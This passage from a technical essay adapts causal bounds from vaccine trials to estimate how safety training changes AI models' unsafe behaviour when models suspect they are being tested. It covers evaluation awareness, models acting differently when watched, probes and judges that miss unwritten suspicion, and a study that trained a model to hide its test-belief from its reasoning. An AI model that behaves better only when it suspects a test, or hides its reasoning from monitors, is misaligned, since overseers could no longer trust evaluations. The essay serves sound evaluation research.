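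The wide range does protect against the error in the earlier example with blatant and subtle prompts, where the true R(0) was zero but the simple formula gave −22%. The earlier checkpoint acted unsafely in 82 of its 500 unsuspecting runs and suspected a test in the other 500, so its unsafe rate without suspicion lies between 8.2% and 58.2%. The later checkpoint's rate lies between 8% and 68%. R(0) is therefore between −729% and 86%, a range that includes the true value but is too wide to be much help in estimating it.

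### Rare unsafe acts

The range can show that training helped only if the worst case after training is better than the best case before it:

Pr(Y = 1, B = 0) + Pr(B = 1) after training < Pr(Y = 1, B = 0) before training

Suppose the trained checkpoint had suspected a test in only 100 of 1,000 runs and acted unsafely in 90 of the other 900. Its unsafe rate without suspicion would be at most 19%, compared with at least 24% for the earlier checkpoint. Training would then have prevented at least 21% of unsafe acts, whatever the hidden common causes. But we cannot prove that training prevented any unsafe acts if the trained checkpoint suspects a test more often than the earlier checkpoint acted unsafely. When unsafe acts are rare, even a low rate of suspicion can therefore rule out a proof.

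OpenAI's coding comparison of Astra and Sol is a realistic case. Astra received 34 serious flags and mentioned a possible test in about 5,200 runs, while Sol received 73 flags and mentioned one in about 1,500. If we assume for simplicity that all the flags came from runs with no such mention, then without suspicion Astra would have received between 34 and about 5,200 flags, and Sol between 73 and about 1,600. The direct comparison is therefore consistent with anything from 98% less serious misbehaviour by Astra than by Sol to 70 times as much.

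It is implausible that Astra would misbehave in all 5,200 of those runs. But the range gives no basis for deciding what number would be plausible, because it allows a rate of 100% among the suspecting runs just as it allows a rate of 0.1%.

Vaccine trials have the same difficulty, since most participants never catch the disease. Axelrod and colleagues applied their method to ENSEMBLE2, a COVID-19 vaccine trial, using a random subset of participants whose side effects the investigators had recorded. In this subset, about 57% of the vaccinated participants and 23% of the placebo group had injection-site reactions. The estimated efficacy was 39%. The trial had not asked participants what they thought they had received, so the researchers generated artificial guesses that made people with side effects more likely to guess "vaccine".

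Without an assumption about whether the message raises or lowers infection, the ranges ran from negative values to close to 100%, so the researchers could not tell whether the vaccine protected anyone. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes worst-case ranges as often uninteresting in practice because they so often include zero.

The lower end of the range is more useful than the upper end for deciding whether to release a model. In the example, the trained model would act unsafely in at least 5% of deployment runs that resemble the test, even if every run in which it showed suspicion would have been safe. A developer with a limit of 1% could therefore reject the model. But to show that a model meets the limit, the developer would need a test in which the model showed suspicion in less than 1% of runs, so the ranges can't show this for a model that often notices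 tests.

The range for a model's behaviour when it believes it is being tested is as wide as the share of unsuspecting runs, so it narrows as suspicion becomes more common. In the simulations by Axelrod and colleagues, which also assumed a direction for the message's effect, a stronger link between side effects and guesses narrowed the range for VE(1) but widened the ranges for VE(0) and VE_T. VE(1) may be worth knowing for a vaccine, but R(1) describes how much training improves a model's behaviour in tests that it recognises, which matters little to users.

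### When a side effect narrows the range

In some trials, investigators can narrow the range by recording side effects, S. This requires that side effects influence infection only by changing what people believe, and that no hidden factor influences both side effects and infection. It still allows for the hidden factor that links belief and infection.

People with and without side effects are then equally prone to infection under any given injection and message. In symbols, E[Y(a,m)] is the same for S = 0 and S = 1. Each group therefore gives a valid range for this quantity, and the true value must lie in both ranges.

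Suppose that the trained checkpoint in the example sometimes remarks that a scenario looks contrived, and that these remarks meet both conditions. The testers sort its 1,000 runs as follows:

| Runs | Without suspicion | Unsafe without suspicion | With suspicion | Range for E[Y(1,0)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark (400) | 40 | 4 | 360 | 1% to 91% |
| Without the remark (600) | 460 | 46 | 140 | 7.7% to 31% |

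The true rate lies in both ranges, so it is between 7.7% and 31% instead of between 5% and 55%. The improvement comes entirely from the runs without the remark, in which the model suspects a test less often. Even if the testers can't narrow the earlier checkpoint's range, the range for R(0) shrinks from between −129% and 89% to between −29% and 83%.

If either condition fails, the two groups may have different unsafe rates, and the testers can only average the two groups' ranges, weighted by group size. The lower end is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 7.7%, or 5%, and the upper end is 0.4 × 91% + 0.6 × 31%, or 55%, which is the range they started with. Sorting runs by prompt doesn't narrow the range either, because different prompts have different unsafe rates, and averaging the ranges for each prompt gives exactly the original range.

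In a vaccine trial, mild side effects may satisfy the conditions. A sore arm can change what people believe without otherwise affecting whom they meet. A severe reaction could directly lower their risk by keeping them at home, although Axelrod and colleagues expect this to matter little because side effects are short compared with the trial. A hidden common cause may be harder to rule out, since anxious people may both report more side effects and avoid infection by staying away from others.

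Using the narrower ranges when the conditions don't hold can exclude the true answer. In one set of simulations, the researchers wrongly assumed that both conditions held. Only the linear-programming range for VE(0) stayed valid at every setting they tried, and the other ranges were wrong or close to it. Choosing the tighter of two estimated ranges also makes the result more sensitive to chance. Intervals that should have included the truth 95% of the time often did so only about 90%. Axelrod and colleagues recommend the wider ranges unless investigators have good reason to accept the conditions.

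A model's remarks about a scenario are likely to fail both conditions. A remark becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can change later behaviour for reasons other than suspicion, for example by making the model reread its instructions. The remark and the behaviour may also share a hidden cause, such as the neurons in QwQ-32B that contribute to both test-related remarks and refusals.

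A better candidate for S is the randomly varied company name suggested earlier, if it affects the model's behaviour only by making the model suspect a test. Such a name works like a weak version of a randomised message about the test.

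## How much do assumptions about direction narrow the range?

The worst-case range is so wide because it puts no limit on one unknown rate, the unsafe rate that the suspecting runs would have had without suspicion. Axelrod and colleagues bounded the corresponding rate in a vaccine trial by assuming the direction in which the message and the hidden cause affect people. Similar assumptions can bound the rate for a model, but the directions are different and the evidence for them is mixed.

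### Two assumptions about trial participants

The message assumption is that hearing "you are vaccinated" doesn't lower the infection rate and hearing "you are unvaccinated" doesn't raise it, compared with hearing nothing:

E[Y(a,0)] ≤ E[Y(a,-1)] ≤ E[Y(a,1)]

This assumption has to hold on average for each injection. It is consistent with people taking fewer precautions when they feel protected, and Axelrod and colleagues think the opposite pattern is unlikely in practice.

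The hidden-cause assumption is that U pushes belief and infection the same way. The outgoing optimists in the earlier example fit this pattern.

It can be hard to tell whether a trait moves belief and infection in the same direction, as the assumption requires. In one part of the paper, anxious participants tend to believe they got the placebo, and they avoid infection by staying home. This fits the assumption, because anxiety lowers both infection and the belief that they got the vaccine. Elsewhere in the paper, anxious participants tend to believe they got the vaccine, and the assumption fails. The paper therefore also gives formulas for a hidden cause that pushes belief and infection in opposite directions.

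Now take the participants who guessed "vaccine", and ask how many would have caught the disease if investigators had told them they were unvaccinated. By the message assumption, no more than actually did. By the hidden-cause assumption, their rate would have been at least as high as that of the people who guessed "placebo", since they are the more outgoing group. Write q(a) for the infection rate in arm a, and q(a,b) for the rate among people in that arm with belief b. Then

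q(a,0) ≤ E[Y(a,0)] ≤ q(a)

Similar reasoning puts E[Y(a,1)] between q(a) and q(a,1). Combining the extremes of the two arms gives

1 − q(1)/q(0,0) ≤ VE(0) ≤ 1 − q(1,0)/q(0)

1 − q(1,1)/q(0,0) ≤ VE_T ≤ 1 − q(1)/q(0)

The upper end for VE_T is just the efficacy that the trial reports in the usual way.

### ENSEMBLE2

Axelrod and colleagues applied these formulas to the same subset of 6,184 ENSEMBLE2 participants as before, counting infections from day 14 to day 56 after the first dose.

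The researchers filled in the missing beliefs at random. Participants with a reaction at the injection site had a 70% chance of being assigned the belief "vaccine" if they later became infected and a 50% chance if they didn't. For participants without a reaction, the chances were 20% and 10%. The researchers made these chances depend on infection so that the data would agree with the message assumption.

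| Quantity | Estimate if there is no hidden common cause | Range under both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| VE(0) | 44.5% | 36.5% to 47.0% |
| VE(1) | 36.0% | 23.9% to 48.9% |
| VE_T | 20.4% | 20.4% to 39.3% |

When the researchers dropped the message assumption, the lower ends for VE(0) and VE(1) fell below −1,000% and the upper ends rose above 99%. In a vaccine trial, the message assumption provides the ceiling on the infection rate E[Y(a,0)]. Few participants became infected, so almost any efficacy is possible without that ceiling. VE_T kept its lower end of 20.4%, which depends only on the hidden-cause assumption, but its upper end rose to 100%.

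The ranges in the table look more precise than they are because they don't account for sampling error. The range for VE(0) is only about 10 percentage points wide, but the 95% confidence interval for its lower end is about 70 points wide, from −7.3% to 63.0%. Because the beliefs are invented, the exercise also can't show whether the ranges contain the vaccine's true effects.

Axelrod and colleagues also tried the narrower formulas that use side effects. In most cases, the lower end of the resulting range was above the upper end. No efficacy value can satisfy such a range, so they conclude that at least one assumption must be wrong for these data. In a small sample, chance could also make the two estimated ends cross.

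### Reversing the directions for a model

Both directions change in a safety test. A model that believes it is being tested should act unsafely less often, not more. The hidden causes that are easiest to find in benchmarks, such as crude requests for a weapon, raise suspicion while lowering the unsafe rate. The reversed assumptions are therefore:

- **Message:** E[Y(a,0)] ≥ E[Y(a,-1)] ≥ E[Y(a,1)].
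- **Hidden cause:** whatever makes the model more likely to suspect a test also makes it less likely to act unsafely.

In the 1,000-run example, 2% of the trained checkpoint's 500 suspecting runs were unsafe. By the message assumption, at least 2% would have been unsafe without the suspicion. By the hidden-cause assumption, at most 10% would have been, because that is the rate in the unsuspecting runs and suspicion falls mainly on runs that are safer anyway. That adds between 10 and 50 unsafe runs to the 50 that the testers saw among unsuspecting runs. The trained model's unsafe rate in deployment is then between 6% and 10%, instead of between 5% and 55%. In symbols,

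q(a) ≤ E[Y(a,0)] ≤ q(a,0)

where q(a) is now a checkpoint's overall unsafe rate and q(a,0) its rate in unsuspecting runs.

The upper limit follows from a covariance. Let g(u) be the unsafe rate without suspicion at level u of the hidden cause. If the checkpoint never suspected a test, its unsafe rate would be the plain average of g(U) over all runs. The unsuspecting runs give a weighted average instead, with more weight on levels where suspicion is rare. The difference between the two is

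q(a,0) − E[Y(a,0)] = Cov( g(U), Pr(B = 0 | A = a, U) / Pr(B = 0 | A = a) )

Both terms in the covariance fall as U rises, so the covariance can't be negative. In the earlier example with blatant and subtle prompts, subtle prompts made up 80% of the unsuspecting runs but only half of all runs. The rate among unsuspecting runs was therefore 16.4%, while the true rate without suspicion was 11%.

For the effect of training, the reversed formula is

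1 − q(1,0)/q(0) ≤ R(0) ≤ 1 − q(1)/q(0,0)

The earlier checkpoint's unsafe rate was 27% overall and 30% in runs where the model did not suspect it was being tested. R(0) is therefore between 63% (1 − 10/27) and 80% (1 − 6/30). Axelrod and colleagues give the same formula in an appendix for a trial in which both directions are reversed.

Its two ends are the same expressions as in the vaccine formula, but swapped. A tester who kept the directions assumed for the vaccine by mistake would get a lower end of 80% and an upper end of 63%, and would know that something was wrong.

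The two assumptions contribute very unequally:

| Assumptions | Earlier checkpoint without suspicion | Trained checkpoint without suspicion | R(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about direction | 24% to 44% | 5% to 55% | −129% to 89% |
| Suspicion lowers the unsafe rate | 27% to 44% | 6% to 55% | −104% to 86% |
| Hidden cause raises suspicion and lowers the unsafe rate | 24% to 30% | 5% to 10% | 58% to 83% |
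| Both of these | 27% to 30% | 6% to 10% | 63% to 80% |

The third row combines the hidden-cause ceiling with a floor set by the unsafe acts that testers saw in unsuspecting runs. This floor requires no assumption about direction. (The appendix sets the floor at zero instead, so there the reversed hidden-cause assumption alone gives no information about VE(0).) In this example, the hidden-cause assumption alone narrows the range almost as much as it does with the message assumption added.

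This is the opposite of the vaccine case, where the message assumption set the upper bound. A message assumption is easier to test than a claim about an unmeasured cause, because investigators can give people or models different messages.

The assumption narrows the range even more when unsafe acts are rare. In OpenAI's coding comparison, the worst-case range for Astra's serious misbehaviour ran from 98% less than that of its predecessor, Sol, to 70 times as much. If we again suppose that none of the flagged runs mentioned a test, Astra's reduction is between about 48% and 55% under both reversed assumptions. The range shrank without any new data because the hidden-cause assumption rules out the possibility that the 5,200 runs in which Astra suspected a test were the most prone to misbehaviour.

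### What a tempting scenario does to the ceiling

If an unusually good chance to cheat also looks contrived, the hidden cause raises both suspicion and the unsafe rate. The trained checkpoint's results could have come about like this:

| Scenarios | Unsafe when not suspecting | Unsafe when suspecting | Unsafe if it never suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (500 runs) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 5% |
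| Tempting (500 runs) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 30% |
| All 1,000 runs | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 17.5% |

The totals are the same as before, but the true rate in deployment is 17.5%, well above the supposed maximum of 10%. R(0) is at most 60%, even if the earlier checkpoint's rate without suspicion was as high as the data allow, so the range of 63% to 80% doesn't contain it. The lower end of that range is still below the upper end, and nothing in the totals would show the testers that the range is wrong.

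If the hidden cause were known to work this way, the floor would become 10% and the ceiling would return to the worst case of 55%. If the same were true of the earlier checkpoint, its rate would be between 30% and 44%, and R(0) would be between −83% and 77%, even if suspicion is known to lower the unsafe rate.

Axelrod and colleagues state the assumption only for people with B = 1, although the limit on E[Y(a,0)] requires it for people with B = 0. In the tempting example, the suspecting runs are unsafe 2% of the time in both kinds of scenario. The reversed condition as printed allows a constant rate, so the example satisfies it but still exceeds the ceiling. Any model that behaves equally well whenever it suspects a test would also satisfy the printed condition. Testers need to ask how the hidden cause affects behaviour when the model suspects nothing.

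If they know which scenario each run came from, they can apply the ceiling to each scenario separately and average the results. Here that gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%, which is the correct 17.5%. The hidden-cause assumption now only has to hold among runs of the same scenario, so it no longer matters whether tempting scenarios look contrived. Averaging these ceilings can also narrow a range. With the blatant and subtle prompts, it lowers the earlier checkpoint's ceiling from 16.4% to 11%. Axelrod and colleagues write that a measured common cause can't narrow the ranges, which is true of the worst-case ranges but not of the ranges these ceilings give.

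In Zhuang and Aranguri's data from Qwen3-32B, the model mentioned a test in about 35% of the runs. It complied, which counts here as the unsafe act, in about 55% of all runs and 65% of the runs with no mention of a test. The worst-case range for its compliance rate without suspicion is 42% to 77%. The two reversed assumptions narrow this to between 55% and 65%, and averaging over the prompts lowers the upper bound to 61%.

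The drop from 65% to 61% is also evidence for the reversed assumption, because it means that the prompts that aroused more suspicion tended to be the ones the model was less willing to answer even when it mentioned no test. But the drop only concerns differences between prompts, so it doesn't show whether the assumption also holds among runs of the same prompt. The prompts were also written to get around a model's safeguards, so the result may not apply to long agent tasks.

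### Does the belief lower the unsafe rate?

Researchers can test the message assumption by telling a model that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models, using 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Each prompt began with the same sentence, followed by one of four notes or by nothing.

| Note added to the prompt | Rise in refusals of harmful requests |
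|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | 2.5 points |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | 7.1 points |
| A configuration tag marks the conversation as a safety evaluation | 9.0 points |
| The conversation is a formal safety evaluation | 13.8 points |

The note about a formal evaluation raised refusals in all 24 combinations of model and language. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 3.9 points.

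These results support only half of the message assumption, because they compare telling a model about a test with telling it nothing. The floor of 6% depends on how telling it nothing compares with telling it that the work is real, and none of the notes said the work was real. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the results may not carry over to models that think at length before they act.

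Nayan and colleagues tried both messages on 35 open models. With no added framing, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Saying that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%. Saying "this is a real situation" also lowered it, to 12.2%, contrary to the assumption that it would raise compliance.

These models may be more careful when they think real people could get hurt. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Alternatively, the sentence may change behaviour by drawing attention to the stakes, without changing what the model believes about being tested. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of that belief.

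If belief in a test raises a model's unsafe rate, the true rate in deployment could be below the 6% floor. A developer deciding whether to release the model would then be overestimating the danger, which is safer than underestimating it. Testers who doubt the message assumption can also drop it without widening the range much. In the example, the range for R(0) grows from 63–80% to 58–83%.

### Tests of capability and tests of safety

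A model that suspects a test of its capabilities has a reason to comply, while one that suspects a test of its safety has a reason to refuse. The message assumption does not distinguish between these suspicions.

The gap in compliance between the two was 32 percentage points in Qwen3-32B's ordinary runs. Zhuang and Aranguri measured the gap again while adjusting the model's internal activity to make it either more or less aware of tests, and found 46 points in one condition and 24 in the other.

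In those comparisons, the model's own suspicion determined which group each run fell into, so hidden causes may account for part of the gap. For instance, a request with a strict format and word count could make the model suspect a capability test and also focus it on completing the task. The request would then raise both suspicion and unsafe acts, as the hidden cause does in the tempting scenario.

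Inserting remarks into the model's reasoning avoids this problem. Zhuang and Aranguri compared eleven remarks about a specific kind of test with the neutral "The user is testing me." Ten moved behaviour in the expected direction, by between 1 and 13 points. The exception was a remark about testing whether the model could "generate such content". Results were similar in OLMo-3-32B-Think, with the same exception.

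But every remark in that experiment mentioned a test, so it didn't measure whether suspecting a capability test leads to more refusals than suspecting no test. It showed only that suspecting a safety test leads to more refusals than suspecting a capability test. The message assumption could therefore fail for a model that mostly suspects capability tests. In the unedited runs, Qwen3-32B refused somewhat more often when it mentioned a capability test than when it mentioned no test, which mildly supports the assumption.

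The mixture of suspicions can also change. Normally, 29% of Qwen3-32B's suspecting runs mentioned only capabilities and 44% only safety. When the researchers pushed the model towards awareness of tests, the shares became 57% and 19%. Training could shift the mixture similarly, and suspicion would then have a different effect before and after training even if it were equally common. The ranges allow the size of the effect to change, because they assume only that its sign is the same at both checkpoints.

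### How large is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how much the belief matters. Garg and colleagues measured a substantial increase of 13.8 points, but they also cite a 2026 paper in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff conclude that evaluation awareness has a limited effect on behaviour, and a 2025 study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. Nayan and colleagues tested 140 combinations of model and framing and found a statistically significant effect in 21. The compliance rate of one model, Qwen2-7B, was 30 points higher when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical.

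Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant effects when a language model judged the responses, but only one when they searched for refusal keywords. Heidari and colleagues compared a probe of six models' internal activity with what the models wrote about being tested, and the correlation was always below 0.19. Two studies that use different measures of awareness may therefore classify runs in almost unrelated ways. An explicit notice in the prompt also differs from a suspicion that the model forms by itself.

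Where R(0) falls in its range depends on how much the belief affects behavior at each checkpoint. If the belief has no effect, the trained checkpoint would be unsafe in 6% of deployment runs, the same as its overall rate in the test. If the belief explains the whole difference between suspecting and unsuspecting runs, the figure is 10%. R(0) is 78% if the belief has no effect at either checkpoint, and 67% if it explains the whole difference at both. R(0) could reach 63% or 80% only if the belief explained the whole difference at one checkpoint and had no effect at the other.

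### Which hidden causes raise suspicion?

The reversed hidden-cause assumption has the most support for benchmarks of harmful requests, where crude prompts and the neurons found in QwQ-32B both have effects in the direction it requires. The neurons could have this effect even among runs of the same prompt.

There is less reason to trust the assumption about direction in agent tasks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys open-weight models in scenarios where an agent can act against its operator. The models' awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. If a task seems implausible because the opportunity to misbehave is too convenient, that convenience would raise both suspicion and the temptation to misbehave. However, most of the models almost never mentioned a test, so there may have been few runs in which a model suspected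 one.

A test suite can easily contain both kinds of hidden cause. The ceiling then holds if the runs where the model suspected a test would, without that suspicion, have been unsafe no more often on average than the other runs. Testers can partly check this by recording, for each prompt, how often the model suspects a test and how often it acts unsafely when it doesn't. If the prompts that raise the most suspicion also have the highest unsafe rates in runs without suspicion, the pooled ceiling is too low.

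### What broke the ranges in simulations

Researchers know the true effect in a simulation, so they can check whether a range contains it. Axelrod and colleagues simulated vaccine trials with a million participants, so chance played almost no role, and then violated one assumption at a time. When both assumptions held, their ranges were narrower than the linear-programming ranges, even after they added a message assumption to the linear program.

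They broke the hidden-cause assumption by giving people with unusually high and unusually low values of U the same tendencies, so that belief and infection no longer rose or fell steadily with U. This did not harm the ranges as long as belief and infection moved together, probably because the distance of U from its average then acts as a hidden cause that satisfies the assumption. When belief and infection moved in opposite directions, the ranges were clearly wrong, especially for VE_T.

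This suggests that safety testers need not worry much about the exact shape of a hidden cause's influence. They do need to get the relative direction right, and in the tempting scenario they would get it wrong.

The ranges were less sensitive to violations of the message assumption. The researchers let belief in the vaccine raise the risk of infection for the placebo group but lower it for the vaccinated. The ranges still contained the true value when the belief cut the odds of infection among the vaccinated by a third, but not when it cut them by two thirds or more. At that point, some ranges had a lower limit above their upper limit.

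Crossed ranges reveal only some mistakes. With the reversed formulas, a checkpoint's own range for E[Y(a,0)] is impossible exactly when its suspecting runs are more unsafe than its unsuspecting ones. In the tempting example, the suspecting runs are far safer, because the belief's strong effect hides the scenario's influence.

Axelrod and colleagues also tested how well confidence intervals work for the ends of the ranges. They used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the original participants and recalculates the result for each. They simulated 1,000 trials with 500 participants each and another 1,000 with 5,000 each. Intervals meant to contain the true end of the range 95% of the time did so 92% to 94% of the time.

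### Many runs on few prompts

The bootstrap assumes that participants are independent of each other, but runs of a model usually aren't, because testers run the same prompts many times. Garg and colleagues point out that responses to the same original prompt are correlated, so treating them as independent makes the margins of error too small.

Giving each prompt equal weight, instead of pooling all the runs, can make the confidence interval much wider. With all runs pooled, Zhuang and Aranguri report a margin of 1.4 points either way for Qwen3-32B's refusal rate in runs that mentioned a test of safety. When they gave each prompt equal weight, the confidence interval for compliance in such runs was 17% to 35%, about six times as wide, because there are thousands of runs but only about 50 prompts.

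A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. If there are n runs in total, m runs per prompt, and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same prompt, the effective number is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 1,000 runs of the trained checkpoint came from 20 prompts with 50 runs each, and ρ is 0.2, the testers have the equivalent of only 93 independent runs. The margin of error on the 6% floor is then about 5 points instead of 1.5. The 10% ceiling depends only on the 500 runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, and its margin is about 6 points, so the trained model's rate could plausibly be as high as 16% even if both assumptions hold. Running the same 20 prompts thousands more times would barely help, because the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 20/0.2, or 100.

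Testers who use the bootstrap should therefore resample whole prompts instead of single runs. When they estimate R(0), they should keep both checkpoints' runs on each prompt together, since a prompt that leads to unsafe behavior in one checkpoint probably does so in the other.

Spreading the 1,000 runs over 200 prompts would cut the margin on the floor to about 2 points. But each prompt would then have only five runs, and on some prompts the model would suspect a test in all five. The ceiling for those prompts is 100%, so testers who want to average the ceilings across prompts need enough runs of each prompt to include some in which the model doesn't suspect a test.

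## How can a model's belief be measured, and what do errors do to the range?

Testers have to infer whether a model suspected a test, and two reasonable methods can differ by a factor of twenty on the same model. Every range so far was calculated by sorting runs as if testers could observe this suspicion directly.

The UK's AI Security Institute used both methods when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage safety research. It counted how often the model mentioned being evaluated without any prompting, and it also asked the model to say which interactions were evaluations. Anthropic published the results in the system card for Opus 4.6, alongside those for two earlier models:

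| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5, but when asked, it recognised evaluation more than three times as often. Which model appears more suspicious therefore depends on the measure used.

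The institute saw no sabotage from Opus 4.6. The worst-case range is as wide as the share of runs in which the model suspected a test, so the limit on its sabotage rate without suspicion depends on how suspicion is measured. That rate is at most 2.3% if only unprompted mentions count, and at most 45.5% if the model's answers to the direct question show what it believed during the tests.

### Reading the reasoning

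Developers usually have a second model, called a judge, read the first model's reasoning and flag any statement about a test. Judges seem to do this well. Donnelly and colleagues checked one judge by hand on 50 passages of reasoning and agreed with it on 47; the other three were false alarms. But a judge's count leaves out any suspicion that the model did not write down.

A low count on one test also doesn't guarantee a low count on another. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, but Apollo Research saw high levels of verbalised awareness in early versions of the model.

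### Asking the model afterwards

Asking a model whether it is being tested can create the belief the question is meant to measure. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a model answering a follow-up question can look back over the whole transcript and combine clues it hadn't combined while working. They add that asking relies on the model answering honestly.

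A model's answer about whether it is being tested may also depend on what it did. A transcript in which an agent passes up an obvious chance to falsify a log looks like a test of honesty, partly because the agent passed it up. Asking the model before it acts, as vaccine researchers do with participants, would introduce the idea of a test into the rest of the run. But testers can copy the run just before the decision, question the copy, and let the original continue. The copy could still lie, or work out more than the original had.

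The 45.5% figure is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. A model that labeled 45.5% of all conversations as evaluations, whether or not they were, would get the same score. The 80% success rate on pairs shows that Opus 4.6 had some ability to tell evaluations from real conversations, but outside that test a model has no second conversation to compare with its own.

### Reading the network's activity

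Probes read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Like the probe for OLMo 3, they risk picking up differences in style between test prompts and real ones.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the test prompts and chat messages as the real ones. Devbunova then tried the probes on chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and on opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogue. Devbunova also trained a second set of probes on all four kinds of prompt.

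| Prompts | Flagged as a test by the usual probe | Flagged after training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0% | 0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |

Devbunova concludes that the usual probe detects layout and that broader training mostly fixes this. That is right if the goal is to identify where a prompt came from, but the bounds depend on what the model believed. A chat message rewritten as a multiple-choice question may well look like a test to the model, while a line of everyday dialogue probably doesn't. The usual probe's apparent errors could therefore be correct readings of the belief, and the probe with broader training may just have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset.

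Neither probe flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. A tester who trusted either probe would therefore record no suspicion on these benchmarks and report a range of zero width.

Heidari and colleagues had more success at separating test prompts from real ones. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe for each of their six models scored above 0.7. But the probes correlated only weakly with written mentions, and for four of the models even the highest correlation was below that of a random direction in the activations.

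*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy shows only that the information it detects is present in the network, not that the network uses it. The paper also lists kinds of clue that models cite when they recognise a test, including rigid formatting, artificial names, a remembered benchmark, and reasoning about what the prompt is for. A probe that has learned to detect only one of these could miss the others.

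Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tried to avoid needing labelled prompts. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. To measure suspicion in Opus 4.6, they generated descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if any description mentioned an evaluation.

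This method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. The rate also fell or stayed level when the researchers made prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing that down.

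The method gives much weaker evidence about how many runs contained such suspicions. The descriptions often invent details, and the any-of-50 rule magnifies small errors. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, the rule would flag about 40% of unsuspecting runs. The method can also undercount. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than appeared in the written text, because the 50 random points rarely landed on the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is suited to comparing conditions, and that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. But the width of a range depends on how often the model actually held that belief.

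### Estimating the chance of a mention

Testers can calculate how likely a model was to mention a test, even if it didn't. Aranguri, a researcher at the company Goodfire, adds the words "The user might be testing" after each sentence of the model's reasoning and records the probability the model gave to each word of the phrase. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would have written the phrase at that point.

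On Kimi K2.5, this calculation separated Fortress prompts from real chats with an AUROC of 0.79, using one run per prompt. A judge that counted written mentions of being tested reached only 0.75 with 100 runs. The calculation reached 0.74 even before the model had written anything.

However, the score hardly differed between runs of the same prompt. Whether a run mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variation in scores, while whether its prompt ever produced a mention explained 24.9%. Perhaps the prompt determines how suspicious the model is, and the model mentions its suspicion in only some runs, by chance. If so, a model that mentions a test in 10% of a prompt's runs may have been equally suspicious in the other 90%, and the worst-case range for that prompt would be 100 points wide instead of 10.

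The right width for the range depends on what changes the model's behaviour. Aranguri points out that the effect may come from the written remark itself, as earlier experiments on Kimi K2.5 suggested. In that case, testers should count remarks, and the narrower range is correct. If the underlying suspicion also matters, testers can't rely on counting remarks or on the narrower range.

The method would also fail on a model that had learned never to write about tests, because the model would give the phrase a low probability even if it strongly suspected that it was being tested.

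### Training a model to leave a sign

These measures are all hard to check because nobody knows what the model believed in a given run, so some researchers have trained models to show their belief in another way.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a model that had learned from documents that evaluators like type hints in code and ordinary users don't. The model used type hints in about 70% of answers when the prompt announced an evaluation and 12% when it announced deployment. Nearly all of the difference occurred when the model mentioned the evaluation in writing. When the researchers told the model to answer without reasoning, the figures were 25% and 11%, and the model almost never mentioned the evaluation.

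So the belief can affect the code without first affecting any written reasoning. But the 14-point gap is a poor estimate of how often the model knew it was being evaluated, because every prompt in the first group told it so. Type hints are evidence of a belief only when the belief is strong enough to change the code. The researchers also describe an intermediate case, in which the model recognises a test and therefore reasons about "professional coding standards", but never mentions the test.

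The marker study by Donnelly and colleagues, with its fictional X100 models, used a marker unrelated to coding. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 artificial documents to add a section sign (§) to its answers whenever it believed it was being evaluated. Qwen discussed this rule at length, which would have revealed its belief, so the researchers kept only its benchmark responses that had the mark and its responses to real chats that didn't. Another model edited out any reasoning about tests or the mark. The researchers then trained Qwen to imitate the edited responses and, in a further round, to prefer them to the originals.

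This mostly hid the belief from anyone reading the model's reasoning. Across 16 datasets, a judge examined 714 responses that the model had marked and found a remark about a test-like question in the reasoning of only 93. The model's use of the mark also changed strongly when the prompt said whether the model was being evaluated.

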